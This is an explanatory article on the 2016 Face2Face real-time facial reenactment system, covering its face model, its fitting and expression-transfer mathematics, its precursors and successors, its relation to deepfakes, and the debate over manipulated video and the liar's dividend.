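# Face2Face (2016): real-time facial reenactment and the early alarm over manipulated video

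## What was Face2Face, and how is it related to deepfakes?

Face2Face is a computer system that changes the expressions of a person in an existing video to match those of someone sitting at a webcam. It works in real time, so the face in the video moves as the person at the webcam does. Five computer scientists built it: Justus Thies and Marc Stamminger of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Michael Zollhöfer and Christian Theobalt of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and Matthias Nießner of Stanford University. They presented it in June 2016 at CVPR, one of the main conferences on computer vision. People often call it an early deepfake or a precursor of deepfakes, but whether either label fits depends on how "deepfake" is defined.

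The system became known through a demonstration video that Nießner posted on YouTube in March 2016. In it, a man at a webcam grimaces, and a politician on a screen makes the same face. *How to get a politician to say just what you want to hear* (2016), an article from the computer security company Sophos, lists George W. Bush, Vladimir Putin, Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the people whose faces the researchers moved in this way. The researchers used ordinary footage. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), the conference paper as later posted online, gives the YouTube addresses of their clips, which include an Independence Day message from Obama, a television interview with Trump, Putin's New Year's address and a singing lesson by a vocal coach.

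That summer the team took a live version to SIGGRAPH, the largest computer graphics conference. *Demo of Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues) describes a booth where visitors choose a YouTube clip and watch on a large screen as their own expressions appear on the face in it. The demonstration won the Best in Show award of the conference's Emerging Technologies programme, according to *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2019), a version of the paper for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

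The team had peaceful uses in mind, such as matching an actor's lips to the words in a dubbed film, or a speaker's lips to a live interpreter's words in a video call. The project's web page at Erlangen, also titled *Demo of Face2Face*, traces the work back to the group's medical research on how patients with a cleft lip and palate healed.

### What the words mean

Facial reenactment means changing the expressions of a person in a video to match someone else's, without changing the person's identity. When the man at the webcam opens his mouth, Bush's mouth opens in the video, but the viewer still sees Bush. The man is the source actor, whose expressions the system copies. The recording of Bush is the target video, the existing footage in which the system alters the face.

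A face swap replaces one person's face in a video with another's, as when a studio puts the star's face on a stunt performer.

In late 2017, "deepfake" meant a face swap made with a neural network, such as a film scene with a famous actress's face on another woman's body. It now means any convincing synthetic or altered video, image or audio of a person, including a cloned voice on the telephone. The "deep" comes from deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers, as the Washington Post's *‘Deepfakes’ are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* explains. A Face2Face video is a deepfake in the broad sense but not in the original one, because Face2Face doesn't swap faces or generate images with a neural network.

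Face2Face is built around a parametric face model, which is a 3D face controlled by a short list of numbers. Changing one number might widen the jaw, and changing another might raise the corners of the mouth. In Face2Face's model, 76 of these numbers, called expression coefficients, describe the expression in a single frame. The system takes these coefficients from the source actor, adapts them to the target person's face, and redraws that face with the new expression.

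Face2Face could not do some things that viewers might have assumed it could. It produced no sound. IBTimes UK pointed out at the time that the software could not reproduce a celebrity's speech, and Thies and his co-authors wrote in 2019 that made-up statements would require a voice impersonator or a separate voice synthesis system. Face2Face also left the target person's head movement and gaze as they were in the original footage. The 2019 version of the paper lists control over the head and the eyes as future work. A speaker who had nodded on a certain word in the original recording still nodded at that moment, even if the nod didn't fit the new mouth movements. Someone who wanted a convincing forgery would have had to choose the clip with this in mind.

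### What came before, and what was new

By 2016, researchers had been altering footage of people to make them appear to say new words for almost twenty years. Video Rewrite, a 1997 system from Interval Research, cut footage of a speaker into short clips, each covering three consecutive speech sounds. Given a new soundtrack, it picked the clips whose sounds fitted best and blended the mouths from those clips into a background shot. It produced good results from eight minutes of footage of a woman reading a fairy tale. With two minutes of footage of John F. Kennedy, filmed during the Cuban missile crisis, it made him mouth "I never met Forrest Gump". His lips fluttered somewhat because such a short recording seldom contained the right sequence of sounds.

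Video Rewrite used a soundtrack to drive the mouth. Vlasic, Brand and colleagues (2005), in *Face Transfer with Multilinear Models*, used a filmed performance instead. Their method extracted expressions, mouth shapes and head pose from ordinary single-camera video of one person, used them to animate a 3D model of another person's face, and rendered that face back into the second person's footage. This was facial reenactment between two people, eleven years before Face2Face. It did not run live, and it copied the inside of the mouth from the source actor, so the target person appeared with the actor's teeth.

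Other groups worked on face swaps. In *Video Face Replacement* (2011), Dale, Sunkavalli and colleagues distinguished their system, which moved the source actor's face and performance together into the target video, from earlier ones, which generally transferred only the performance. Their system needed no special cameras and little manual work. A result of about ten seconds took about twenty minutes to process, and both faces had to point within 45 degrees of the camera.

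Titles from this period don't reliably describe what a system did. *Automatic Face Reenactment* (Garrido, Valgaerts and colleagues, 2014) describes a face swap, which put a webcam user's face into an existing video and kept the original actor's performance. Garrido's next system, *VDub* (2015), did perform reenactment, altering an actor's mouth movements to match a dubbed soundtrack. VDub was slow, needed every frame of a sequence before it could begin, and filled the mouth with generic computer-drawn teeth. Theobalt, who later worked on Face2Face, co-authored both papers.

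The closest predecessor to Face2Face was *Real-time Expression Transfer for Facial Reenactment* (2015), by the same five researchers and Levi Valgaerts. It already transferred expressions from one person to another in real time, but it filmed both people with an RGB-D sensor, a camera that measures depth as well as colour. That requirement kept the system in the laboratory. According to a news item reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Watch a man manipulate George Bush’s face in real time*, the team controlled the expressions of someone in the same room in 2015 and was doing so with YouTube videos a year later.

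Face2Face removed the need for a depth sensor, using only monocular RGB video (ordinary colour video from one camera) of the source actor and the target. The target could therefore be almost any recording of a face, including one of a person who had never agreed to take part. On its Erlangen page, the team described the advance modestly and accurately: "we can edit pre-recorded videos in real-time on a commodity PC." A Logitech webcam filmed the source actor, and a desktop computer with one high-end graphics card produced about 28 altered frames a second.

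The paper makes the stronger claim that Face2Face was the first real-time reenactment method to use colour video alone. This holds if reenactment means redrawing a face inside moving footage so that the result could pass for the original recording. Two earlier real-time systems did not do this. In 2010 Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues let a user steer another person's face by fetching photographs with a similar expression from a collection, but the result jumped from one picture to the next. In 2011 Jason Saragih and colleagues animated a face from a single image by tracking a sparse set of points and copying the user's mouth.

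Face2Face's largest advance in 2016 was that it needed only a webcam, a good desktop computer and a clip from the internet. Its gains in image quality were smaller. Thies and colleagues judged its speed and visual quality similar to those of their 2015 system, except for the mouth, which the older system had filled with artificial teeth. They also called VDub's results highly realistic. Film studios had been altering faces convincingly for much longer, but they needed experts and a great deal of time.

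Face2Face worked in real time only after it had processed at least part of the target video, because it took the inside of the mouth from other frames of that video. If the clip was very short or the speaker hardly moved, the system lacked the mouth shapes it needed and the result suffered. So although it could alter a recorded speech in real time, it could not alter a live broadcast of an unknown speaker from the first second.

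### The face swap that gave deepfakes their name

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses. Free code for the method soon circulated, and the technique became known by the user's name.

The method is based on the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks over many images until the rebuilt images resemble the originals.

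To swap the faces of two people, A and B, the software trains two autoencoders that share one encoder. Call the encoder $E$ and the two decoders $D_A$ and $D_B$. Training aims at

$$D_A(E(x_A)) \approx x_A \quad \text{and} \quad D_B(E(x_B)) \approx x_B,$$

where $x_A$ is any picture of A's face and $x_B$ any picture of B's. The encoder has to serve both people with the same short list of numbers, so it tends to record what varies in both of them in the same way: where the head points, how the mouth is open, where the light comes from. What makes A look like A ends up mostly in A's decoder.

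After training, the software passes each frame of B through the shared encoder and rebuilds the face with A's decoder instead of B's, $D_A(E(x_B))$. This produces A's face with B's expression, which the software pastes over B's face in the frame. The user needs hundreds or thousands of pictures of each person and must train the system again for each new pair of people.

Set beside Face2Face, this is close to a mirror image.

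| | Face2Face (2016) | Autoencoder face swap (late 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose face the viewer sees | The person in the target video | Someone who was not in the video |
| Whose expressions the viewer sees | The source actor's, from a webcam | Those of the person originally filmed |
| What draws the new face | A 3D face model, plus mouth images from the target video | A neural network |
| Preparation | About 20 seconds to fit the face model to a person | Hours or days of training for each pair of people |
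| Use | Live | Frame by frame, after training |

Face2Face is a computer graphics system. For each frame, it uses mathematical optimisation to find the numbers that make its 3D face model look as much as possible like the face in the picture, then renders the result much as a video game renders a character. The model contains statistics about how human faces vary, but no neural network learned to generate the images. Early on, observers confused Face2Face with systems that use such networks. One comment in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Face2Face*, a collection of posts from a forum for programmers, calls it "another scary GAN proof of concept", referring to generative adversarial networks, which are neural networks that learn to generate images.

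Face2Face was a precursor to deepfakes in its effect, but not in its technique. More than a year and a half before the Reddit videos, it showed a wide public that a home computer could make a real person appear to mouth words he had never spoken. It also made the danger plain, and the 2019 version of the paper has a section on the risk that people would use such tools to defame others or spread false news. But the 2017 deepfake code uses no parametric face model, no expression coefficients and no search for matching mouth images. It came out of research on neural networks, and would very probably have appeared even if nobody had built Face2Face.

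### What did descend from it

Face2Face has its own line of successors, in which neural networks took over the work of the graphics software one stage at a time.

Synthesizing Obama, a similar system from the University of Washington, appeared in 2017 and produced video of Obama speaking from a recording of his voice. A neural network turned the sounds into mouth shapes, and then, as Newswise describes it, the system blended those shapes onto an existing target video and adjusted the timing. Face2Face also fitted a new mouth into old footage, and the neural network only replaced its source actor. Synthesizing Obama needed a lot of data, though, and worked only for Obama, of whom it had about 14 hours of video.

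Deep Video Portraits (2018), on which four of the five Face2Face authors worked, used a neural network to produce the final image. Like Face2Face, it fitted a parametric face model to both people. It then rendered a crude synthetic head, which a network trained on footage of the target person turned into a photorealistic frame, including hair, neck and background. Because the network generated the whole frame, the head no longer had to stay where it was in the original recording, and the source actor could control head position, gaze and blinking. Electronics360's *AI System Can Change Actor’s Face to Match Dubbed Audio* (2018) presents Max Planck Institute work of this kind as a tool for film editors, who could change an actor's expression and head position after the shoot.

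The full Face2Face team took a different route to the same goal in the same year. *HeadOn* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2018) transferred torso and head movement, expression and gaze in real time, but it needed a short depth-camera recording of the target person. Face2Face had been alarming partly because it could alter existing footage, such as a politician's old speeches. HeadOn could not do this, because nobody has depth recordings of those speeches.

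In 2019 Thies, Zollhöfer and Nießner published a method that uses neural textures. In ordinary computer graphics, a texture is a picture wrapped around a 3D shape, such as a photograph of skin on a model of a head. A neural texture holds learned numbers instead of colours, and a neural network translates them into the final image. The texture and the network are trained together, so the network can learn to make up for errors in the 3D shape. Facial reenactment was one of the paper's main applications.

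The renderer was the first part of Face2Face to be replaced. Deep Video Portraits used a network to draw the skin, supply the mouth and blend the edges, which Face2Face had done in separate, hand-designed steps. Neural textures then replaced the stored skin colours. These systems still used the parametric face model to measure expressions and transfer them. The First Order Motion Model (2019), by Aliaksandr Siarohin and colleagues, removed that too. It learned from video which points on a face to follow and needed no 3D face model.

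The same line of research led to Synthesia, a London company that Nießner co-founded in 2017. It sells videos in which a synthetic presenter speaks a typed script. In 2019 it altered a film of the footballer David Beckham so that he appealed for action against malaria in nine languages, a use close to the dubbing that the Face2Face paper had proposed. In a discussion reproduced by HN Theater, another founder gave staff training as a typical use, saying that many workers prefer a two-minute video in their own language to a five-page document. The founder also said that the actors whose likenesses appear receive a fee and a share of the revenue.

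Real-time reenactment no longer needs a target video. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou released LivePortrait, which animates a single portrait photograph with the expressions and head movements of a person on camera. It generates each frame in about 13 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. Face2Face took its mouth images from footage of the target speaking, whereas LivePortrait's network generates the inside of the mouth, even when the photograph shows the lips closed.

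## How does it put one person's expressions on another person's face in real time?

Suppose a man at a webcam raises his eyebrows and opens his mouth while a clip of George W. Bush plays. Face2Face fits its face model to the webcam frame to get 76 coefficients describing his expression. It then calculates the coefficients that would make the same change to Bush's face and uses them to redraw it. Next, it searches the clip for an image of Bush's mouth in a similar position and blends the face and mouth into the current frame. These steps take about 36 milliseconds on the graphics card.

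### The face model

The model is a mesh of about 53,000 points, called vertices, which form 106,000 triangles. Thies and colleagues describe a face with two formulas:

$$M_{\text{geo}}(\alpha, \delta) = a_{\text{id}} + E_{\text{id}}\,\alpha + E_{\text{exp}}\,\delta$$

$$M_{\text{alb}}(\beta) = a_{\text{alb}} + E_{\text{alb}}\,\beta$$

$M_{\text{geo}}$ lists the position of every vertex, and $a_{\text{id}}$ is the average face at rest. Each of the 80 columns of $E_{\text{id}}$ is one way people's faces differ from that average, and the 80 numbers in $\alpha$ set how much of each to add. The 76 columns of $E_{\text{exp}}$ are movements, such as a dropping jaw, and the expression coefficients in $\delta$ set the size of each movement. For one person, $\alpha$ stays fixed while $\delta$ changes from frame to frame.

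$M_{\text{alb}}$ gives each vertex its albedo, the colour of the skin without lighting or shadow. The albedo is the average colour $a_{\text{alb}}$ plus the 80 patterns of variation in $E_{\text{alb}}$, each weighted by its own number in $\beta$.

The shapes and colours come from laser scans of 200 people. The 80 shape columns account for 86% of the variation in those scans, according to *State of the Art on Monocular 3D Face Reconstruction, Tracking, and Applications* (Zollhöfer, Thies and colleagues, 2018). Most of the people scanned were white, so the colour patterns do not cover all skin tones. When someone's skin falls outside them, the fitting procedure adjusts its estimate of the lighting to make up the difference, which is physically wrong but generally does not harm the tracking. The 76 expression columns are a compromise between range of expressions and speed; recent films have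 used hundreds for a single digital actor.

To turn the mesh into a picture, the system also needs the head's position and orientation, the camera settings and the lighting. A rotation $R$ and a shift $t$ place each vertex $v$ relative to the camera, $\Phi(v) = Rv + t$. A projection $\Pi$, which depends on camera settings $\kappa$ such as the focal length, maps that point to a position in the image. The lighting $\gamma$ consists of 27 numbers, which are the weights of nine smooth patterns for each of red, green and blue. This lighting model assumes matt skin, distant light and a face that casts no shadows on itself.

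### Fitting the model to a frame

The system finds all these numbers by trial and comparison. It renders a face from its current estimate, compares the result with the video frame, and corrects the estimate. With $\mathcal{P}$ standing for all the unknown numbers together, it minimises

$$E(\mathcal{P}) = w_{\text{col}}E_{\text{col}}(\mathcal{P}) + w_{\text{lan}}E_{\text{lan}}(\mathcal{P}) + w_{\text{reg}}E_{\text{reg}}(\mathcal{P}).$$

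By convention $E$ is called an energy, and a lower value means a better fit. The colour term is

$$E_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert C_S(p) - C_I(p)\rVert_2 .$$

$C_S(p)$ is the colour of the rendered face at pixel $p$, $C_I(p)$ is the colour in the video frame, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of pixels that the rendered face covers. The term averages the colour differences without squaring them, because squaring would let a few pixels that the model can't reproduce, such as those in a lock of hair, dominate the fit.

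The colour term works well only when the estimate is already close. If the rendered lips lie over the man's chin, a small shift in any direction may make the match worse, and the search gets stuck. The landmark term prevents this:

$$E_{\text{lan}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f_j \in \mathcal{F}} w_{\text{conf},j}\,\lVert f_j - \Pi(\Phi(v_j))\rVert_2^2 .$$

A separate program finds a set $\mathcal{F}$ of landmarks, which are recognisable points in the frame such as the corners of the mouth. Each landmark $f_j$ has a matching vertex $v_j$ on the model, and the term penalises the squared distance between them in the image. The weight $w_{\text{conf},j}$ is the program's confidence score for that landmark. Zollhöfer and colleagues write that without the landmarks the system couldn't reliably follow fast movements or strong expressions.

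Landmarks alone would be too coarse, as the same team had found with its depth-camera system in *Real-time Expression Transfer for Facial Reenactment*. With landmarks only, the model was off by an average of 0.73 pixels in the image and 6.48 millimetres in space. Adding the colour term cut the errors to 0.12 pixels and 3.26 millimetres. Adding depth data as well reduced the error in space to 2.26 millimetres but left the error in the image almost unchanged at 0.13 pixels. This helps to explain why Face2Face could do without a depth sensor, since viewers see a reenacted video only as a flat image and alignment in the image therefore matters most.

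The regularisation term keeps the face plausible. The system divides each of the 236 face numbers (80 for shape, 80 for colour and 76 for expression) by its standard deviation, the typical amount by which that number varies. With $z_1, \dots, z_{236}$ standing for the results, the term is

$$E_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{236} z_k^2 .$$

It therefore grows as the face moves away from the average. Without it, the search could match the pixels with a grotesquely distorted face.

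The weights are $w_{\text{col}} = 1$, $w_{\text{lan}} = 10$ and $w_{\text{reg}} = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. A larger weight doesn't mean a more important term, because the terms have different units. If all 236 face numbers lay one standard deviation from the average, $E_{\text{reg}}$ would be 236 and would add only 0.0059 to the energy. This pull toward the average is weak and matters mainly where several different faces would fit the picture about equally well.

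### Solving the problem in milliseconds

Sums of squares are much easier to minimise than sums of plain distances. The solver therefore uses iteratively reweighted least squares, which rewrites each colour difference $r$ as

$$\lVert r(\mathcal{P})\rVert_2 = \frac{1}{\lVert r(\mathcal{P}_{\text{old}})\rVert_2}\cdot\lVert r(\mathcal{P})\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{\text{old}}$ is the estimate from the previous round. During a round the fraction is a fixed weight. A pixel with an error of 0.1 gets weight 10 and a pixel with an error of 0.5 gets weight 2, so pixels that the model explains badly count for less. After each round the solver updates the weights.

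Within a round, the solver takes one Gauss-Newton step. It treats every error as if it changed in a straight line when the unknowns change, and solves

$$J^{\top}J\,\Delta = -J^{\top}F$$

for the correction $\Delta$. $F$ is the list of all errors, and the matrix $J$ records how much each error changes when each unknown changes slightly. Each pixel's part of $J$ is independent of the others, so the graphics card can compute them in parallel. An exact solution would waste time, since the next round changes the equations anyway, and the solver makes do with four steps of an approximate method called preconditioned conjugate gradients.

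Face2Face also works on lower-resolution versions of the image, which speeds up the search and makes it less likely to get stuck on a poor fit. In live use it takes eight Gauss-Newton steps per frame, spread over two resolutions. Each step needs a new rendering of the face. Thies and colleagues explain in the 2019 version that switching between rendering and solving takes almost no time because both share the graphics card's memory.

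### Learning the two faces beforehand

A single ordinary picture does not determine the shape or skin color of a face. A frontal view barely shows how far the nose sticks out, and a dark cheek could be dark skin or skin in shadow. If the system estimated everything from scratch in each frame, it could mistake part of an expression for one of the person's permanent features.

The system avoids this by fitting six frames of each person together before the live session. The shape $\alpha$, skin colour $\beta$ and camera settings $\kappa$ must be the same in all six, while expression, head position and lighting may differ. A nose that is too long may go unnoticed in the frontal frame, but it fits poorly in frames where the head is turned. The joint problem has 814 unknowns besides the camera settings: 160 for shape and skin colour, plus 109 for each frame (76 for expression, 6 for head position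 and 27 for lighting). Solving it takes about 20 seconds. The system also estimates the camera settings, so it can use clips from unknown cameras.

Part of this preparation was manual. Users of the original Face2Face had to pick the frames with the leftmost and rightmost views of the face, according to *FaceForensics* (2018), which used a variant of the method to make a large collection of altered videos.

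Once the live session starts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed, and each new frame leaves only the 109 numbers to find.

### Transferring the expression

The fit to the webcam frame gives the man's coefficients, $\delta^{\text{src}}$. The simplest next step would be to put them straight into Bush's face model. The 2015 system did nearly that, after subtracting each person's neutral expression. In tests of that system, the target actor (Bush's role here) could end up with the source actor's personal style of smiling or talking, because the same coefficients don't produce quite the same expression on two differently shaped faces.

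Face2Face copies the change in the face's surface instead. The idea comes from Sumner and Popović (2004), in *Deformation Transfer for Triangle Meshes*, who used it to make a model of a camel move like a model of a horse. For every triangle $i$ on the man's face, a $3 \times 3$ matrix $G_i$ describes how the triangle has turned, stretched and skewed compared with his resting face. The system looks for the coefficients $\delta^{\text{tgt}}$ that make the triangles on Bush's face change in the same way:

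$$E(\delta^{\text{tgt}}) = \sum_i \lVert G_i V_i - \hat{V}_i \rVert_F^2 .$$

$V_i$ holds two edges of triangle $i$ on Bush's resting face, and $\hat{V}_i$ holds the same edges with the new expression. The subscript $F$ means adding up the squares of all entries. If the skin beside the man's mouth stretches by a tenth, the skin beside Bush's mouth should also stretch by about a tenth, relative to its own starting shape.

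Sumner and Popović had to solve for the position of every vertex and make sure that neighbouring triangles stayed attached. Face2Face solves only for the 76 coefficients, and any choice of these gives a connected, smooth face. Because the edges depend linearly on the coefficients, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta^{\text{tgt}}} \lVert A\,\delta^{\text{tgt}} - b \rVert_2^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A^{\top}A\,\delta^{\text{tgt}} = A^{\top}b .$$

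$A$ has six rows for each triangle, about 636,000 in all, but only 76 columns, so $A^{\top}A$ is a small $76 \times 76$ matrix. It depends on the face model and not on the frame, so the system does the most computationally demanding part of the calculation once, in advance. Only $b$, which contains the man's current expression and Bush's resting face, changes from frame to frame.

### Finding a mouth and blending it in

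The face model covers only skin, not teeth or tongue, so Face2Face takes the mouth from the target video. The teeth, lips and colouring then belong to the right person, and the system only has to find a frame in which the mouth has roughly the right shape. A mouth copied from the source actor would have the wrong person's teeth, and the artificial teeth of the 2015 system looked unnatural when the mouth opened wide.

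It scores each frame $t$ of the clip by its distance from the wanted mouth:

$$D = D_p + D_m + D_a .$$

$D_p$ compares expression coefficients and head rotation. $D_m$ compares distances between landmarks, such as the gap between the lips. $D_a$ compares appearance, and has two parts:

$$D_a = D_l + w_c D_c, \qquad w_c = e^{-D_m^2} .$$

$D_l$ compares the candidate's fine pattern of light and dark with that in the webcam frame. $D_c$ compares the candidate with the mouth picture used a moment ago, which favours continuity. The weight $w_c$ is 1 when the landmark distances match perfectly and falls to about 0.02 when $D_m$ reaches 2. Continuity therefore counts for little when the man's mouth suddenly opens and the mouth picture should change quickly.

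To save time, the system sorts the clip's frames in advance into 10 clusters of similar mouths and picks the most typical frame from each. During the live session, it compares the mouth it needs to show with only these 10 frames.

Switching directly from one mouth image to another would make the mouth flicker. To prevent this, the system prepares an appearance graph, which links every frame of the clip to every other and records how much their mouths differ. It uses the graph to find a frame that resembles both the last mouth shown and the newly chosen one, then aligns the old and new mouth images and blends them pixel by pixel.

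Finally, the system corrects the mouth's brightness for the lighting in the current frame and combines the original frame, the mouth and the rendered face as layers. The rendered skin is more detailed than 80 colour numbers would allow. According to Zollhöfer and colleagues, Face2Face creates a detailed skin texture for that person by taking colours from the video and dividing out the estimated lighting.

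### Speed

In one of the paper's three timed examples, fitting the face model takes 22.06 milliseconds per frame on the graphics card, transferring the expression takes 3.98, and drawing the final image takes 10.19. The total is 36.23 milliseconds, or about 27.6 frames a second. Landmark detection (5.97 milliseconds) and the mouth search (1.90) run at the same time on the computer's main processor, so they don't slow the system down. The other two examples ran at 28.1 and 28.4 frames a second.

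The computer had an Nvidia Titan X graphics card and an Intel Core i7-4770 processor. The webcam captured 30 frames a second at 640 × 480 pixels, and the altered video was 1280 × 720. The face on the screen lagged behind the actor by about three frames, or a tenth of a second, which the team attributed to the webcam and its connection to the computer.

### How good were the results?

Thies and colleagues compared their face tracking with four other systems. They judged it slightly more accurate than a real-time tracker by Chen Cao and colleagues that also used ordinary video, and closer to the outline of the face than a slower method by Fuhao Shi and colleagues. Its results were similar to those of their own 2015 system and of FaceShift, a commercial product, both of which used depth cameras. The evidence is mostly side-by-side pictures.

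Face2Face reports a test of reenactment that used one video of an actor as both source and target, so that a perfect system would reproduce the original exactly. The test measured how far the details of the face had shifted in the output. The mouth images came from the first 1,093 frames. The average error was 0.33 pixels on those frames and 0.42 pixels on the remaining 1,093, where the system had to use mouth images from the first half.

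These errors are small, and the modest increase suggests that the mouth search works on new frames of the same recording. But the test is easy because the same person is on both sides, so the system never has to transfer an expression to a differently shaped face, which is its main purpose. A shift in pixels also doesn't capture everything a viewer might notice, such as a smile that looks wrong for that person.

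The paper's stated aim was to make alterations "virtually impossible to notice", but the team did not test whether viewers noticed them. Other researchers later did. In his 2017 dissertation, Thies described the results a little more cautiously, as "nearly photo-realistic".

### Where the method breaks down

The simple lighting model handles hard shadows and shiny skin poorly. It can't reproduce the sharp edge of a shadow beside the nose, for example, so the face model fits the video less accurately and the redrawn face lacks the shadow.

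Beards and long hair can disturb the fit. The face model contains no facial hair, so the colours don't match where it covers a beard. Zollhöfer and colleagues explain that the solver can then lower the error by shrinking or shifting the whole face away from the beard.

The mouth search is the weakest step when the target clip is short or static, and the mouth then jumps or looks distorted. *FaceForensics* calls the stock of mouth pictures "one of the most limiting factors" of the method.

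Fine wrinkles are missing because the 76 coefficients describe only the broad movement of a face. A transferred frown lowers the brows without creasing the skin between them. The 2015 system copied wrinkles from the source actor, which looked implausible when the two people had very different skin. The Face2Face paper does not describe doing this.

The 2015 paper also mentions that the new face may not completely cover the original after a strong change of expression. Face2Face probably has the same problem, since it too lays a new face over the old one. If Bush's jaw is wide open in the clip and the man at the webcam keeps his mouth shut, part of the old chin can show below the new one.

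## What alarm did it raise, and have the fears come true?

The demonstration video alarmed people despite the flaws. In March 2016 Sophos said that the faces occasionally looked uncanny but might well fool viewers who weren't expecting a fake. It imagined people watching a live speech without knowing who was really talking.

Readers of the academic blog Crooked Timber soon saw a less obvious danger. In the comments on *Did that really happen* (2016), one predicted that people could now undermine any evidence shown to the public, and another joked about having an "all-purpose alibi". When someone asked whether a forger could hijack a press conference, a reader who had looked at the paper correctly answered that this was not possible.

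After the American presidential election in November 2016, journalists began to treat Face2Face as the next stage of "fake news". Nick Bilton's January 2017 Vanity Fair article set the pattern. Bilton paired Face2Face with Adobe VoCo, a prototype that could speak typed words in a person's voice after analysing about 20 minutes of recorded speech (Boing Boing, 2017). A passage reproduced by OODA Loop predicts that ordinary people would one day fake clips as easily as they had written fake news stories during the election.

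The Guardian's *The future of fake news* (2017) called Face2Face "a fun plaything" on its own and said that a synthesised voice would make it more convincing. *Fake News 2.0* (2017), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, covers the same research in much the same order, but wrongly calls voice synthesis Face2Face's "unique selling point". The error probably comes from a misreading of the Guardian's sentence about adding a voice.

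The American radio programme Radiolab first broadcast an episode on the subject, *Breaking News*, in 2017 and posted it again in 2019. Its reporter asked Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting altered images then at Dartmouth College, whether to be terrified. Farid said yes, because faking a recording would always be easier than detecting the fake.

Farid himself used the word "terrifying" in CBS News' *Expert warns of "terrifying" potential of digitally-altered video* (2018), but apparently about Adobe's voice program, which the report described just after showing a clip of Face2Face. His worst case was that a fake video would show a politician announcing a nuclear launch, and the other country would retaliate within minutes. Senator Mark Warner expected manipulated video to be "the new reality" by 2020 at the latest.

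In October 2018 the European Commission invited the researchers to Brussels. Nießner and Thies (2018) write in *EU Commission* that they demonstrated Face2Face live at a conference on protecting the 2019 European elections from outside interference.

### How the researchers answered

Nießner gave his fullest early reply in a 2016 interview with the Washington Post, which also ran as the Daily Herald's *Q&A*. He said people already regularly watched synthetic images in films such as *Avatar*. The interviewer objected that nobody expects this of a news clip on YouTube. "But maybe they should," Nießner said. He added that Face2Face made no difference to a government bent on deception, which could already pay for such work. He then conceded, "But we're opening that editing ability they have to everybody."

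That concession matters more than the reassurance before it, because most of the alarm was about what would happen when the cost fell.

Nießner said the question "gets a bit old", blamed the media for stirring up fear, and said the team was there to help with commercial applications. Asked at the end about journalism, he suggested that the interviewer write a positive story.

Thies was more conciliatory that May in *Researchers present facial manipulation software*, an interview with his university, FAU. He called the risk of manipulation high, but said that good editing tools had long existed and that he hoped the paper and video would make people more aware. He also mentioned a planned doctoral project on detecting fake videos.

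His example of earlier editing was an odd choice, because it better illustrates people doubting a genuine recording than a successful forgery. In 2015 German television showed the Greek finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, raising his middle finger, and Varoufakis said someone had doctored the footage. The satirist Jan Böhmermann then claimed to have faked it, but his broadcaster explained that the claim was itself the joke.

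The tone had changed by 2019, when Thies and colleagues added a section on misuse to the magazine version of their paper. They repeated the point about films almost word for word from their project page, but they also named defamation and "fake-news" as risks and called the method a "game changer" because it makes the technology "accessible to non-experts". They hoped that public demonstrations would teach people to think more critically about video, especially when its origin is unproven.

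In a later press release from the German science news service idw, Thies says that his work "raises the bar" so that not just anyone can make a fake that goes unnoticed. He means that knowing how fakes are made helps researchers build better detectors. That may be true, but it is in some tension with the 2019 statement that Face2Face made video editing accessible to non-experts.

Thies and colleagues do not appear to have released the Face2Face code. Their project page links to the paper, supplementary material, video, talk and poster, but not to a program, and gives no reason. Commercial plans and fear of misuse are both plausible explanations. Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) treats the choice of what to release as one of the few ways researchers can limit harm. Withholding the Face2Face code achieved little. In 2017 the programmer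 Dat Tran published an imitation called face2face-demo, which used a freely available neural network trained on a speech by Angela Merkel. Free face-swap code followed within months.

### Does knowing about fakes protect people?

The researchers hoped that demonstrations would protect the public, but this could work only if people who knew about fakes became more doubtful, doubted mainly the fakes, and had some way of finding out the truth afterwards. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, who worked on similar systems at the University of Washington, suggested to Radiolab that knowing about fakes would make people more doubtful, but added, "My guess, I don't know." Nießner went further in the Daily Herald interview, saying that fakes would make no real difference if people knew that every video was fake. People who believed every video was fake would be hard to deceive with one, but they would also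 learn nothing from real videos.

The second assumption is the weakest. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 clips are fake, and that a warning makes viewers reject a fifth of the clips they would otherwise have believed. Viewers who would have believed all 1,000 would then reject 2 fakes and 198 genuine recordings. These numbers are invented, but whenever fakes are rare, general suspicion will lead viewers to reject many more genuine recordings than fakes.

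In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron circulated a paper, *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*, describing how a person can benefit by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They called this advantage the liar's dividend. The excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns that convincing fakes exist, so public education can make the problem worse.

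Bilton's example on Radiolab was the Access Hollywood tape, released in October 2016, in which Donald Trump boasts about grabbing women. Viewers only hear Trump for most of the tape, and Bilton was sure he would have called it fake if voice cloning had been available. Trump apologised for the remarks when the tape came out, but in November 2017 the New York Times reported that he had since suggested privately that it was not authentic.

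Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend*, which appeared online in 2024. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they described real political scandals and varied the politician's response. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent, even among supporters of other parties. These false claims worked when the scandal was reported in text but were largely ineffective when people saw video. They also didn't lower people's trust in the media generally.

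In these experiments, the liar's dividend was small for video, which is what Face2Face alters. But the experiments took place before good text-to-video generators were publicly available, and the result may not hold now that people see synthetic video every day.

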